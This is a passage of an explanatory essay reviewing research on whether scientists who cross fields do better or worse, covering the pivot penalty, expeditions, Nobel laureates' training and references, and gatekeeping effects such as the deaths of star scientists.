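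These are good reasons to think that being pushed off a topic hurts, but they are less reliable for estimating how much a pivot reduces hits. Dividing the fall in hits by the rise in pivot size gives a penalty of about 19 points for a full pivot among the repeat citers, more than four times the 4.1 points in the table above. That calculation is valid only if a retraction affects later work through pivoting alone, and a retraction might also make readers suspicious of the whole topic, including papers by people who stay. Forced moves may also be much worse than chosen ones. A researcher who has just lost the basis for their work takes whatever topic is available, while Delbrück had spent years looking for a simple organism before he found phages.

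A smaller test shows the difficulty more plainly. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008, and 64 failed. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies. Their average pivot rose by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The same division implies that a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so this may be chance, but it would also fit if failed replications damaged later papers in ways other than by prompting pivots.

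COVID-19 pulled researchers towards a new topic instead of pushing them off an old one. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. The papers hadn't had time to build up citations, so the team scored each one by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. Larger pivots were again associated with lower scores, including among researchers who wrote both COVID-19 papers and other papers that year. COVID-19 teams had about 1.5 more authors than usual for their fields and more first-time collaborators. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with higher impact, but neither they nor funding removed the penalty.

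The penalty was less consistent for COVID-19 work. Larger pivots were linked to less journal success in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some of that gap must be noise, since a field needed only 20 papers to count. But the specialists were new to this virus too, so it would make sense for newcomers to be at less of a disadvantage.

### Unusual references without the benefit

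Papers with large pivots cited more atypical combinations of journals, but the rest of their references were also much less conventional. In the study by Uzzi and colleagues, which Jones also co-wrote, papers with unusual journal pairs did far better when most of their references were highly conventional. An obvious explanation for the pivot penalty is that researchers who move bring in unusual material but lack a grounding in the new field's conventional work.

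Newcomers to a field do worse than specialists even when both cite equally conventional sets of journals, so conventionality doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Hill and colleagues compared papers from 2010 that were all within the middle 2% for conventionality. A full pivot still lowered the chance of a hit by about 10 percentage points, much the same as when they compared the middle half of all papers. Someone who looked up a method last month can cite the same work as someone who has used it for ten years, so perhaps a paper benefits from a familiar base only if its authors know that literature well.

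The studies of journal pairings are compatible with the view that depth matters more. They show that certain combinations do well, but a researcher can't get the same benefit merely by citing further afield. Many successful combinations may come from people who already knew the material, or from teams in which each member contributed a part they knew.

### What critics of the study say

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published an evaluation of the working paper before it appeared in *Nature*. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the paper's broad applicability and strong data, but thought it did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator suggested that the timing of rewards or changing preferences among journals might explain the results, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

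The published version uses citation windows of up to ten years, which mostly answers the concern about timing. The team also recalculated the pivots using 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals, and the penalty remained, although only 5% of papers then had a pivot above 0.5. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out. The penalty became steeper over time in 88% of fields, which could mean that moving has become harder as knowledge accumulates, or that editors have become less welcoming to newcomers.

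For the question of breakthroughs, the most serious criticism is that the pivot penalty may miss the later benefits of changing fields. A pivot score compares one paper with its author's work from only the previous three years. Someone who moves to a new field and stays there will soon have a low score again, because their recent references will come mostly from the new field's journals. By the time Delbrück and Luria published the fluctuation test in 1943, Delbrück had been working on phages for about five years. His part in it would probably have counted as a small pivot, and its success as evidence for staying in one's field. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing each paper with everything its author had published before, and they still found a penalty. But they measured how the new paper did, not what the move eventually led to. A move may carry a real penalty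 and still be worth making if the researcher writes a few poor papers while learning the field and later does great work in it.

### Pivots and expeditions

Evidence on expeditions, in which researchers write for an audience outside their own field, seems to contradict the case for depth. Shi and Evans found that papers aimed at the audiences furthest from their authors' own fields were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. Hill and colleagues, however, found that papers drawing on sources furthest from those their authors had used before were less than half as likely as average to be hits. Both studies covered millions of papers, but their designs differ in almost every respect.

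| | Pivots (Hill and colleagues) | Expeditions (Shi and Evans) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | From the journals an author recently cited to those the new paper cites | From the journals where the authors have published to the one publishing the new paper |
| Authors' past | Previous three years in the main analysis | All journals in their publication record |
| Compared with | Papers from the same field and year, and other papers by the same person | Random papers from the same database |
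| Hit | Top 5% | Top 10% |
| Adjusted for field | Yes | No, only for year |
| Adjusted for differences between people | Yes, in some analyses | No |

The different thresholds matter least, since Hill and colleagues found a penalty for the top 10% as well, and the definitions of distance matter more. Here is how four imaginary papers would probably score.

| Paper | Pivot | Expedition |
|---|---|---|
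| A physicist applies familiar methods to a biological problem and publishes in a biology journal, citing mostly physics | Small | Long |
| A physicist who moved to biology ten years ago publishes in a biology journal | Small | Fairly long |
| A biologist relies on physics for the first time but publishes in their usual journal | Large | Short |
| A physicist takes up biology, cites mostly biology and publishes in a biology journal | Large | Long |

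The two results conflict only if they concern the same papers. Both studies could be right if successful expeditions mostly resemble the first two rows and failed pivots mostly resemble the last two. A researcher might do well by taking familiar tools to a distant audience, or by learning a new field thoroughly before trying to change it, but do badly by relying on knowledge picked up in a hurry.

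Papers like the one in the first row may be too rare to solve the problem. Shi and Evans found that scientists favour journals similar to the one they are publishing in, so a physicist who wants to publish in a biology journal will usually have to cite a good deal of biology, and will therefore pivot to some extent. The paper on forecasting COVID-19 had a pivot score of 0.95 because the cited journals had changed, yet its author may well have brought familiar tools to the epidemic. The author's earlier work on crime used self-exciting processes, in which each event makes further events more likely, and the same mathematics suits infections. Neither measure directly records whether researchers are using methods they already know.

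The studies' different statistical adjustments could also explain part of the conflict. Shi and Evans did not adjust for field, so differences in citation habits may have inflated the benefit of expeditions if researchers move into heavily cited fields more often than out of them. Able and well-connected scientists may also be more likely to get a paper into a distant journal. Shi and Evans did not compare the same scientists' work with and without an expedition, so they can't show whether the expedition itself helped.

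The distance formula also creates a problem with general journals such as *Nature*. Shi and Evans calculate the distance between two journals as 1 − Σ θ_d φ_d, where θ_d and φ_d are the journals' probabilities of belonging to region *d* of their model. Two specialist journals that belong entirely to the same region are at a distance of 0. But a general journal with a probability of 0.1 in each of ten regions is at a distance of 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9 from any specialist journal in one of those regions, and also 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.9 from itself. Publishing there would therefore look like a long expedition even for authors who had never published anywhere else. Papers in the leading general journals attract many citations, so some of the apparent benefit of expeditions may come from appearing in those journals.

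Selection also matters, because Shi and Evans had no data on papers that journals rejected. Hill and colleagues partly filled this gap with 1.07 million preprints (papers that researchers post online, usually before a journal accepts them) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of the preprints with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with about two thirds of those with the largest. If the same proportion applied to their main sample, the hit rate for the largest pivots would fall from 2.2% of published papers to about 1.5% of all papers written. That is a fall of about one third, although Hill and colleagues describe it as two thirds.

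On balance, the pivot study is better evidence about what happens to researchers who move, because it compares people with themselves and papers with others in their field. Its results make it hard to maintain that drawing on unfamiliar literature improves a typical researcher's next paper. Researchers may still succeed by taking familiar tools to a distant audience, since a paper can have both a small pivot and a long expedition, but neither study tested this. A test would need both scores for the same papers, the same definition of a hit, and comparisons within each person's career.

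### Teams of beginners

Teams with a larger share of beginners tend to write more disruptive papers, which counts against the view that depth matters more. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, found this in a study of more than 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020. They counted authors as beginners if they had no earlier publications. A disruptive paper is one that later work cites without also citing the work it built on. The pattern held in all 19 disciplines and every decade. Teams with more beginners also made more atypical combinations and cited less popular work.

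The share of beginners on a team correlated only weakly with disruption (0.11), accounting for about 1% of the variation. A paper that cites very little can also get a high disruption score more easily, because later researchers have few earlier works to cite alongside it. Teams with more beginners received fewer citations overall, as the depth view would predict, although their most disruptive papers were often highly cited.

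These results don't contradict the pivot penalty, because Hill and colleagues left out researchers with fewer than five publications, and a beginner has no previous work to move away from. A beginner also isn't necessarily an outsider, since a doctoral student may have spent years studying a field before publishing in it. The results fit the claim that specialists grow attached to their theories better than the claim that knowledge from other fields helps. Experience still seemed to matter, since among teams with the same share of beginners, those whose other members had produced more disruptive work tended to produce more of it again.

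## Whether the very best scientists cross fields more than their peers

The pivot penalty is an average over millions of papers, so the very best scientists might escape it. Citations give little sign of that, since papers in the top 0.1% were far more often small pivots than large ones. But prize-winning work is often not the most cited. Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack (2020), in *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields*, picked one key paper for each winner of a science Nobel from 1995 to 2017. The median key paper had fewer citations than 435 other papers published within a year of it.

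Studies of prizewinners seem to contradict each other about how much winners cross fields, mostly because they measure different things. Some measure how broadly the winner trained, and others count the fields cited in the winning paper. A biologist with a physics degree who won for a paper citing only biology would look broad in the first kind of study and narrow in the second.

### Degrees in two fields

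By 2022, science Nobel Prizes, including economics, had been awarded for 533 discoveries. In 54% of cases, the discoverer already held degrees in two or more academic fields. The share was 69% in medicine and biology but 39% in physics. Among another 228 major discoveries drawn from textbook lists of great scientists, the share was 42% for those made in the Nobel era. By comparison, about 25% of people with US doctorates had a master's degree in a different field, according to 2021 figures from the National Science Foundation.

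Taken at face value, these numbers favour the crossing view. Imagine 1,000 scientists who make 100 Nobel-winning discoveries between them. If 250 of them trained in two fields and made 54 of the discoveries, their rate is 54/250, or 21.6%. The other 750 made 46, a rate of 6.1%. Scientists who trained in two fields would then be about three and a half times as likely to make such a discovery:

(0.54 / 0.25) / (0.46 / 0.75) ≈ 3.5

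The 54% for laureates (Nobel Prize winners) and the 25% for doctorate holders measure different things. The first includes any two degrees in different fields, while the second includes only a master's in a different field from the doctorate. A physics graduate who goes straight into a doctorate in biology counts towards the first but not the second. The 25% is therefore too low for this comparison, and whether laureates cross fields more than their peers depends heavily on how much too low it is.

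| Share of peers with degrees in two fields | Implied advantage of two fields |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 times |
| 40% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times |
| 54% | none |
| 60% | a disadvantage (0.8 times) |

The first row uses a published figure and the others use assumed ones, but a share of 40% or 50% doesn't seem far-fetched if bachelor's degrees count.

Another difference is that the laureates trained in many countries over more than a century, while the 25% figure covers Americans in every subject. A medical degree followed by a doctorate in physiology may also count as two fields, although that is a common route into medical research. Using 25% as the base for every field gives a ratio of 6.7 in medicine and biology and 1.9 in physics. This gap may arise because biologists in general hold more mixed degrees than physicists do. That is a simpler explanation than broad training helping biologists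 much more, though the latter is also possible. A fair test would compare each laureate with people who trained in the same field, country and decade.

Even then, a higher share among laureates wouldn't prove that the second degree helped. About 30% of Nobel discoverers worked at one of today's top 25 universities, which employ roughly 0.6% of the world's researchers. Able, well-connected students may find it easier both to earn a second degree and to get into the laboratories where discoveries happen.

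### Hobbies and second sciences

A person's degrees don't show what they taught themselves. For *Polymathy Among Nobel Laureates as a Creative Strategy*, Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein (2022) searched biographies, memoirs and personal statements for the interests of all 773 people who won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2008, including those in literature and peace. They sorted lasting interests into seven areas: crafts, performing arts, artistic writing, humanities and social sciences, sciences, nature activities, and sports. In both physics and medicine, there were twice as many laureates with interests in two or more areas as with interests in only one. In economics, there were nineteen times as many. Many laureates also combined interests within their professional area, including 84% of those in medicine.

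The first of these measures has little to do with crossing scientific fields, because a chemist who climbs mountains counts as broad even if every paper they write is about the same family of compounds. The 84% figure is more relevant because it concerns interests within the sciences.

Biographies are also an uneven source. Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein report that laureates' interests were far broader than those of typical professionals, but few typical professionals have biographies that record their interests. Even among the laureates, the search found evidence about only 80% of the scientists. If two thirds of that 80% had a second interest and none of the other 20% did, the true share would be about 53% instead of 67%.

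Some individual cases are more persuasive because the second interest was visibly useful in the scientist's work. The chemist Dorothy Hodgkin grew up partly on her parents' archaeological digs, where she learned to record finds in drawings. She later became a pioneer of X-ray crystallography, where an eye for shape is useful. The economist Maurice Allais, who also worked in physics, noted that economists and geophysicists face the same problems when they analyse measurements over time, and he applied methods from each field to the other. Ronald Ross, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on malaria, developed the statistical idea of a random walk to explain how the disease spreads.

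But Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein selected these examples to illustrate a strategy, and laureates may overstate how deliberate their careers were. The examples also leave out scientists who painted and composed but discovered nothing, so they can't show whether the painting helped.

### Prizewinners and their closest rivals

The best comparison of individual scientists matches prizewinners with non-winners who had done equally well. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Innovativeness of Celebrated Scientists and Their Embeddedness in Collaboration Networks*, started with 2,460 scientific prizes, most of them much less exclusive than a Nobel. They matched each of 4,470 winners with up to five scientists in the same discipline who had never won. These non-winners had begun publishing within two years of the winner, had total papers and citations within 30% of the winner's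 before the prize, and had similar yearly records leading up to it. The full sample contained 23,562 people.

One measure was the integration score, which is higher for papers with more diverse references. Prizewinners scored higher than their rivals both before and after the prize. The difference was 0.004, on a base of 0.188.

That is a very small gap. Suppose a paper has 100 references, 75 to one subject and 25 to another, and the distance between the subjects is 0.5. Its score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Moving one reference from the larger group to the smaller raises the score to 0.1924, an increase slightly larger than the difference between prizewinners and rivals. The gap between disciplines is far larger, with papers by the physicists in the study averaging 0.175 and those by the geologists 0.235. With 2.8 million observations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

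If drawing on several fields helps a scientist collect citations, the rivals will have benefited too, because the matching required them to be as highly cited as the winners. The result is therefore good evidence that prizewinners cross fields hardly more than other successful scientists, but weaker evidence that they cross no more than ordinary ones.

Tian and colleagues also measured how often winners and their rivals wrote papers that combined a conventional base with a few atypical pairs, the mixture that did best in the study by Uzzi and colleagues. The two groups were about equal until a year or two before the prize. Afterwards, such papers made up between 7% and 14% of everyone's output, and the winners' share was about 1.5 percentage points higher. Winners also kept their collaborators for slightly less time (4.86 years on average, against 5.11 for rivals) and wrote on topics that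 overlapped less with their earlier ones.

If unusual combinations set future winners apart, the gap should have opened well before the prize. Perhaps winning gives scientists the money and security to try unfamiliar material, or attracts collaborators from elsewhere. *The boundary-spanning mechanisms of Nobel Prize winning papers* (Sebastian and Chen, 2021) cites a study of laureates from 1900 to 2016 that found nothing remarkable about their careers before the Nobel, but dramatic changes in the direction of their research afterwards. Some of the crossing that people associate with great scientists may therefore be a result of their success.

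Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that scientists' hot streaks, or runs of unusually high-impact work, tend to begin after a period of exploring varied topics. Once the streak starts, the scientists concentrate on fewer topics. Neither exploring nor concentrating was linked to a streak by itself, so the order seems to matter. The same was true of artists and film directors. However, a chemist can explore many topics without leaving chemistry, so this is evidence for the value of exploring, but not necessarily of crossing fields.

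### What the winning papers cite

Top scientists' papers look narrower than the scientists themselves. One study compared the papers behind the Nobel Prizes in medicine from 1900 to 2016 with papers by non-winners from the same year and field, on the same topic. The prizewinning papers drew on a less diverse set of references. Matching by topic matters because some subjects need several fields whoever studies them. For instance, almost any paper on brain scanning will cite some physics.

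A separate analysis of 835 key papers from the physics, chemistry and medicine prizes had similar results. Between 1975 and 2005, the prize papers in medicine cited work from 0.6 to 2.5 fewer disciplines, on average, than medical papers in general. Across all three prizes, the number of disciplines cited rose from about 3 in the first half of the twentieth century to 8 after 1980. This is weak evidence of more crossing between fields, because the average reference list grew proportionally more over the same period, from 11 works to 35.

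In medicine, Shi and Evans found that Nobel papers combined diseases, chemicals and methods in unusually novel ways, but cited a less novel mix of journals than average.

For each laureate, Shi and Evans used only the most cited of the papers linked to the prize. This could easily have picked the wrong paper in some cases, but it makes the low context scores more convincing. Papers with surprising contexts tend to be cited more, so this choice should have raised the scores.

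They also examined papers by winners of 137 other prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry. These papers had more novel contents than the average paper with similar citations, but not consistently more novel contexts. This is a crude test because the sample includes up to 30 years of each winner's work, most of which had nothing to do with the prize.

The evidence from physics is less certain. The landmark articles that Fontana and colleagues examined had average scores for atypical references, which suggests that their range of references was ordinary rather than narrow.

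Reference lists can also understate how much a paper drew on other fields. An author who borrows a well-known instrument may cite nobody for it, and a colleague from another department may contribute a method that adds only one citation. This would affect ordinary papers too, so it can't easily explain why prizewinning papers look narrower than others on the same topic. Still, "narrow" here describes the literature a paper cites, not everything its authors knew.

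### Papers that join clusters

Sebastian and Chen concluded the opposite, that Nobel papers are exceptionally good at spanning boundaries. They studied eight papers behind three prizes in medicine. For each one they built a network of works cited in the preceding years, linking two works if some paper had cited both. An algorithm sorted the network into clusters of closely linked works. A new paper spans a boundary if it cites works from different clusters that no earlier paper has cited together.

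They used seven measures of this. The simplest, entropy, records how evenly a paper's references are spread over the clusters:

E = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of the references that belong to cluster *i*. If they are all in one cluster, the entropy is 0. An even split between two clusters gives 0.69, and an even split among eight gives 2.08. Shinya Yamanaka's 2006 paper on turning mature cells back into stem cells scored 2.10, the highest in its network.

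The other results were mixed. John Gurdon's 1962 paper on frog cells came first or joint first on all seven measures, but only six papers in its small network had made any new links. John O'Keefe's 1971 paper on brain cells that respond to an animal's location came first on five measures, but the two clusters it joined were so close in topic that they had the same label. Joining them was an achievement, though most people would say O'Keefe stayed within neuroscience. Yamanaka's second paper, from 2007, ranked 356th for entropy.

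Neither of Yoshinori Ohsumi's two papers on how cells recycle their parts ranked higher than 12th on any measure, so Sebastian and Chen merged the two reference lists into one imaginary paper. When that wasn't enough, they changed a setting to make the network larger, and the merged paper then ranked first on two measures.

Merging may be reasonable when a discovery is spread over several papers, but a merged paper has more references and so more chances to make new links. Judging the result would require merging pairs of ordinary papers in the same way for comparison. For another prize, the study merged the winning paper with a second paper by the same laureates, selected partly for its high scores. The study shows that some prizewinning papers connect separate lines of research, but it is too small, and its method was adjusted too freely, to outweigh the comparisons with papers on the same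 topic.

### Whether prize committees favour single fields

Shi and Evans argue that prizewinning papers are narrow because of how prizes are awarded, which would be consistent with the best scientists crossing fields more than their peers. Anyone can cite a paper, but awards usually come from a single discipline, whose members may undervalue work that is only partly in their field. There is also evidence that the Nobels neglect interdisciplinary discoveries, particularly those between physics and the life sciences.

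If prize committees have even a modest bias against work that crosses fields, a study of prizes alone could make such work look much rarer than it is. Suppose that 30 of every 100 breakthroughs cross fields, and that a committee is twice as likely to choose one that doesn't. Cross-field work would then receive 30 / (30 + 2 × 70), or about 18%, of the prizes.

The prizes are concentrated in a few fields. Ioannidis and colleagues placed the key papers behind the prizes on a map that divides science into 114 domains. Particle physics, cell biology, atomic physics, neuroscience and molecular chemistry together accounted for 52.4% of the prizes but only 10.2% of all papers. Most domains, including statistics and plasma physics, had no prize. This concentration doesn't by itself show a bias against crossing fields, because a committee could give every prize to cell biologists and still prefer those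 who used the most physics.

*Taking census of physics* (2019) reports that no Nobel Prize in physics went to the subfield of interdisciplinary physics between 1985 and the paper's publication, and attributes this to the prize's fixed nineteenth-century categories. But plasma physics fits comfortably within those categories and received no prize either. Two subfields without prizes are too few to show what the committee was avoiding.

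Other good evidence suggests, however, that Nobel committees are quite willing to reward work that crosses fields if the result fits one of their categories. Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein point out that of the first thirty Nobel Prizes in chemistry, four went to founders of physical chemistry and nine to pioneers of biochemistry. The 1979 prize in medicine was for the CT scanner, which combined X-rays with computing. Several physicists who moved into biology also won Nobels, in medicine or chemistry. The chemistry committee has been especially flexible, since its prizes from 1995 to 2017 fell in 20 of the 114 domains, compared with 10 for physics and 15 for medicine.

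Prize-giving habits also change. In 2024 the Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, although Hinton is a computer scientist. According to *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025), more than 20% of the awards that physics societies made that year went to work in both physics and computer science. Such work received only 3.71% of the awards from the Association for Computing Machinery and 0.57% of those from the IEEE, an engineering society. These last two figures are not for 2024 alone, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how a discipline treats work that crosses fields depends on who gives the prize.

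Two further facts make it unlikely that bias explains everything. Textbook authors can include any discovery they like, yet the discoverers they listed were less likely than Nobel laureates to have degrees in two fields (42% compared with 54%). Small pivots are also far more common than large ones among the top 0.1% of papers by citations, which no committee selects. Neither fact shows how widely a winning paper draws on other fields, so a bias against wide-ranging papers could still exist, though its size is unknown.

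### Broad people and focused papers

This evidence best fits a scientist with fairly broad training who writes a focused paper. They might learn physics as a student, spend years in biology, and then see an unexpected connection between two biological facts. The paper would have surprising contents but an ordinary context, since it would cite biologists. The hot-streak result, in which people explore first and concentrate later, fits this too.

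The claim about papers is better supported, at least in medicine, where studies using different methods agree and one compared papers on the same topic. In physics and chemistry, the safest reading is that prizewinning papers are about as wide-ranging as others. The claim about people has much weaker support. Laureates often have broad backgrounds, but nobody has compared them with peers of the same field and generation, and the best-matched study of prizewinners found a difference of about one reference in a hundred.

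It also isn't clear that the scientists with degrees in two fields wrote the narrowly focused papers, because the studies of degrees and the studies of reference lists used separate data. If 54 of 100 discoveries came from people with degrees in two fields and 46 from people with degrees in one, the narrowest papers could all be among the 46. Scoring the breadth of references in both groups' winning papers would settle this, and most of the data already exist.

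Evidence about laureates is awkward for the claim that researchers selected for success tend to cross fields. Ioannidis and colleagues mapped all 40,819 papers by the laureates they studied, and these clustered in the same few domains as the prizewinning papers. They remark that most laureates, like most other scientists, work largely in a single discipline. Their map pools everyone's papers, so it can't show how far any one person moved. Still, it seems to fit people who brought something from another field and then stayed better than people who kept crossing fields.

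## Whether the cost of crossing comes from learning, gatekeepers or the subjects

Researchers usually do worse when they move into unfamiliar literature, and this pivot penalty could have several causes. Learning a second field takes years, and longer as the burden of knowledge grows. Editors, reviewers and senior figures may keep newcomers out. Or there may be few useful connections between the two subjects, even for a newcomer who is well informed and welcome.

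A language model trained on most of the published literature doesn't need ten years to read up on a second field, so any difficulty that comes from human learning time might largely vanish. The effect of gatekeepers would depend on who judges the model's work, since a proof-checking program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, but a journal editor may not. Any difficulty that comes from the subjects themselves would remain however much the model had read.

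Hill and colleagues' comparison of papers within the same journal suggests that unfamiliar readers are not the main cause, but it doesn't separate the effects of learning from those of the subjects. Events that suddenly changed one of these factors are more informative.

### When Soviet mathematics became public

For decades, mathematicians in the Soviet Union could seldom travel to the West, publish there or work with foreigners. They made more progress in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than in others. When the Soviet system collapsed, foreign mathematicians learned of their results almost at once. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years, until a Soviet mathematician told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

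Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used this event to compare specialists with generalists. They followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000, and scored how widely each had published before the collapse:

diversification = 1 − √(Σ s_i²)

Here s_i is the share of a person's papers in subfield *i*, out of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who split their papers equally between two scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.29. The specialists in the study all scored 0, and the generalists were the most diversified tenth, with scores above 0.29.

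The team measured output by counting each paper as one plus its number of citations. In subfields where the Soviet results made little difference, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to generalists' after the collapse, to 0.78 times its earlier level. In the subfields that changed most, the equivalent figure was 83% higher (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43), so specialists' output rose by about 43% relative to generalists'. Papers in the top 5% by citations showed a similar pattern.

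Most of the difference between fast and slow subfields came from generalists. Those in fast subfields did 37% worse than generalists in slow ones, while specialists in fast subfields did 16% better than specialists in slow ones. This fits well with the explanation that generalists are held back by how much they have to learn, because a person who follows several subfields has less time to keep up with each when new results come quickly. Competition from emigrating Soviet mathematicians is a less likely explanation, since the pattern also held in Japan, where there is no record of such immigration.

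But the flood of new results also gave specialists more to combine within their own field. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that specialists in a slow field gradually use up the promising combinations of what they know, which makes outside ideas more valuable. New results reduce the need to borrow from other fields. That would be true for any researcher, however fast they read, and the study can't show how much of the 43% this effect explains.

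Success also brought specialists in the fast subfields up to 59% more distinct collaborators than generalists gained, which would have increased their lead. Everyone in the study was a theoretical mathematician, so a "generalist" can be someone who worked in three branches of pure mathematics. The results therefore probably understate how much a mathematician would have to learn to work in biology.

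### When a sensor became cheap

Sometimes a new tool removes the need to learn a skill. In 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a device for its Xbox games console that tracks players' movements. Programmers soon found ways to use it with ordinary computers, which let researchers record body movements without expensive equipment.

Teodoridis's *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* uses the Kinect's arrival to study how a sudden fall in the cost of a technology changes research teams. Teams had less need of motion-sensing specialists, and specialists from other areas became more involved. In Microsoft's *Kinect for Windows helps decode the role of hand gestures during conversations* (2014), a researcher who used the device to study gestures said that it reduced technical troubleshooting and left more time for the research problem. Microsoft was promoting its own product, but the time saved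 is a plausible reason for the newcomers' involvement.

The newcomers joined by collaborating with generalists, which suggests that cheap equipment didn't remove every barrier to crossing fields. Somebody still had to recognise what motion sensing could do for a problem in another area. Nagle and Teodoridis (2020) also used the Kinect to examine this step in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, treating varied experience as a way for skilled researchers to recognise and use knowledge from outside their own areas.

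### Problems that companies gave to outsiders

Companies can post research problems on InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly, and offer prizes for solutions. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems posted by 26 firms, with an average prize of about $30,000. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. The firms judged solutions without knowing who had sent them, so a solver's reputation or field could not count against them.

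Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 29.5%. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a physicist who solved a stubborn chemical engineering problem by applying principles of electromagnetism.

Of the 993 people who had submitted solutions, 320 completed a survey, including 39 winners. They rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). The odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each point further from their expertise. This supports the crossing view only weakly, because the estimate was significant only at the 10% level and became less certain when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams.

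People who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, and 72.5% of winners said they had based their solution at least partly on one that they or others had developed before. Many winners were probably specialists who saw a new use for something they already had. If so, they resemble researchers on an expedition more than researchers who pivot.

Winning solvers spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions. That is far less than it takes to learn a field, but insiders had already done some of the hardest work. Company scientists had chosen a problem worth solving and worked with InnoCentive's staff to write a short description that outsiders could understand, with a clear test of success. Much of the difficulty of entering a field may lie in learning to choose and define problems this way, and the study doesn't show how well outsiders would have done without the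 help.

The results also depend on which problems reached the website. Suppose a company's specialists solve 900 of 1,000 problems and post the other 100, of which outsiders solve 30. The outsiders have solved 30 problems that the specialists did not, but that is only 3% of the company's problems. The website's actual successes also took many attempts. Each problem attracted about ten submissions on average, and only 75 of the more than 1,600 submissions won.

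Outsiders may have an advantage on such problems because specialists get stuck in their habits. In a 1942 experiment that Teodoridis and colleagues describe, people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. They then got puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. None of them found it, but over 60% of a second group, whom the experimenter had warned to be careful, did. Habit can keep people from seeing an easy answer, but most of the second group overcame it without any knowledge from another field.

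### When a leading scientist dies

Jeppesen and Lakhani also describe the prize of up to £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, insisted that only an astronomical method could work. But the practical solution was an accurate clock, built by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker. An expert with Newton's influence could easily discourage people from trying a different approach.

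*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested whether eminent scientists have this effect by examining what happened after they died. The study identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of them had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm defined a subfield by finding other papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. The study compared these 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 others in which similar scientists were still alive.

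After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average, according to the working-paper version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of the extra papers came from scientists who hadn't been active in the subfield before. These papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

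A death doesn't make a subject easier to learn or change how its molecules behave, so the increase is good evidence that something about the people in a subfield had kept outsiders away. The effect may look small, but it comes from removing only one person and leaving everyone else in place.

The stars don't seem to have blocked outsiders directly. Fewer than 1% of them sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a subfield's leader deterred outsiders, and most of the new entry came where the star had been especially accomplished. A star's close collaborators could still restrict entry after the star died. Fewer outsiders entered when those collaborators had influence over grants or journals, and there were signs of the same in tightly knit subfields.

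A subfield's leader can deter newcomers without being hostile to them. A young biochemist might avoid the subfield because its leader would probably solve the best problems first. A faster or better-informed newcomer might have less reason to fear this ordinary competition.

The study provides less evidence about crossing between whole disciplines because its subfields are tiny, typically with about 60 papers at the time of the star's death. One was defined by a single paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores. He led 12 papers in his last five years, and each defined its own subfield. An "outsider" to one of these could be another yeast biologist working on a slightly different question.

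### How reviewers and funders treat crossing

Outsiders who enter a field still have to get grants and publish papers. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council. The more widely a proposal ranged across distant fields, the less likely it was to win a grant, even after they adjusted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

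This could reflect prejudice, but proposals that cross fields may also be weaker on average, as the pivot penalty would suggest. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided part of this problem in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by assigning medical research proposals to reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so a newcomer might do better with a reviewer who knows less about the subject.

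Journals seem to treat some kinds of crossing more favorably than others. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, studied submissions to 62 scientific journals, including rejected papers. Papers with references from a wider range of fields were more likely to be accepted, while papers whose topics spanned several fields were less likely to be. Reviewers may welcome a borrowed method but be wary of a paper that doesn't clearly belong to their field. If so, an archaeologist who reports a radiocarbon date would get published more easily than someone whose subject is half archaeology and half nuclear chemistry.

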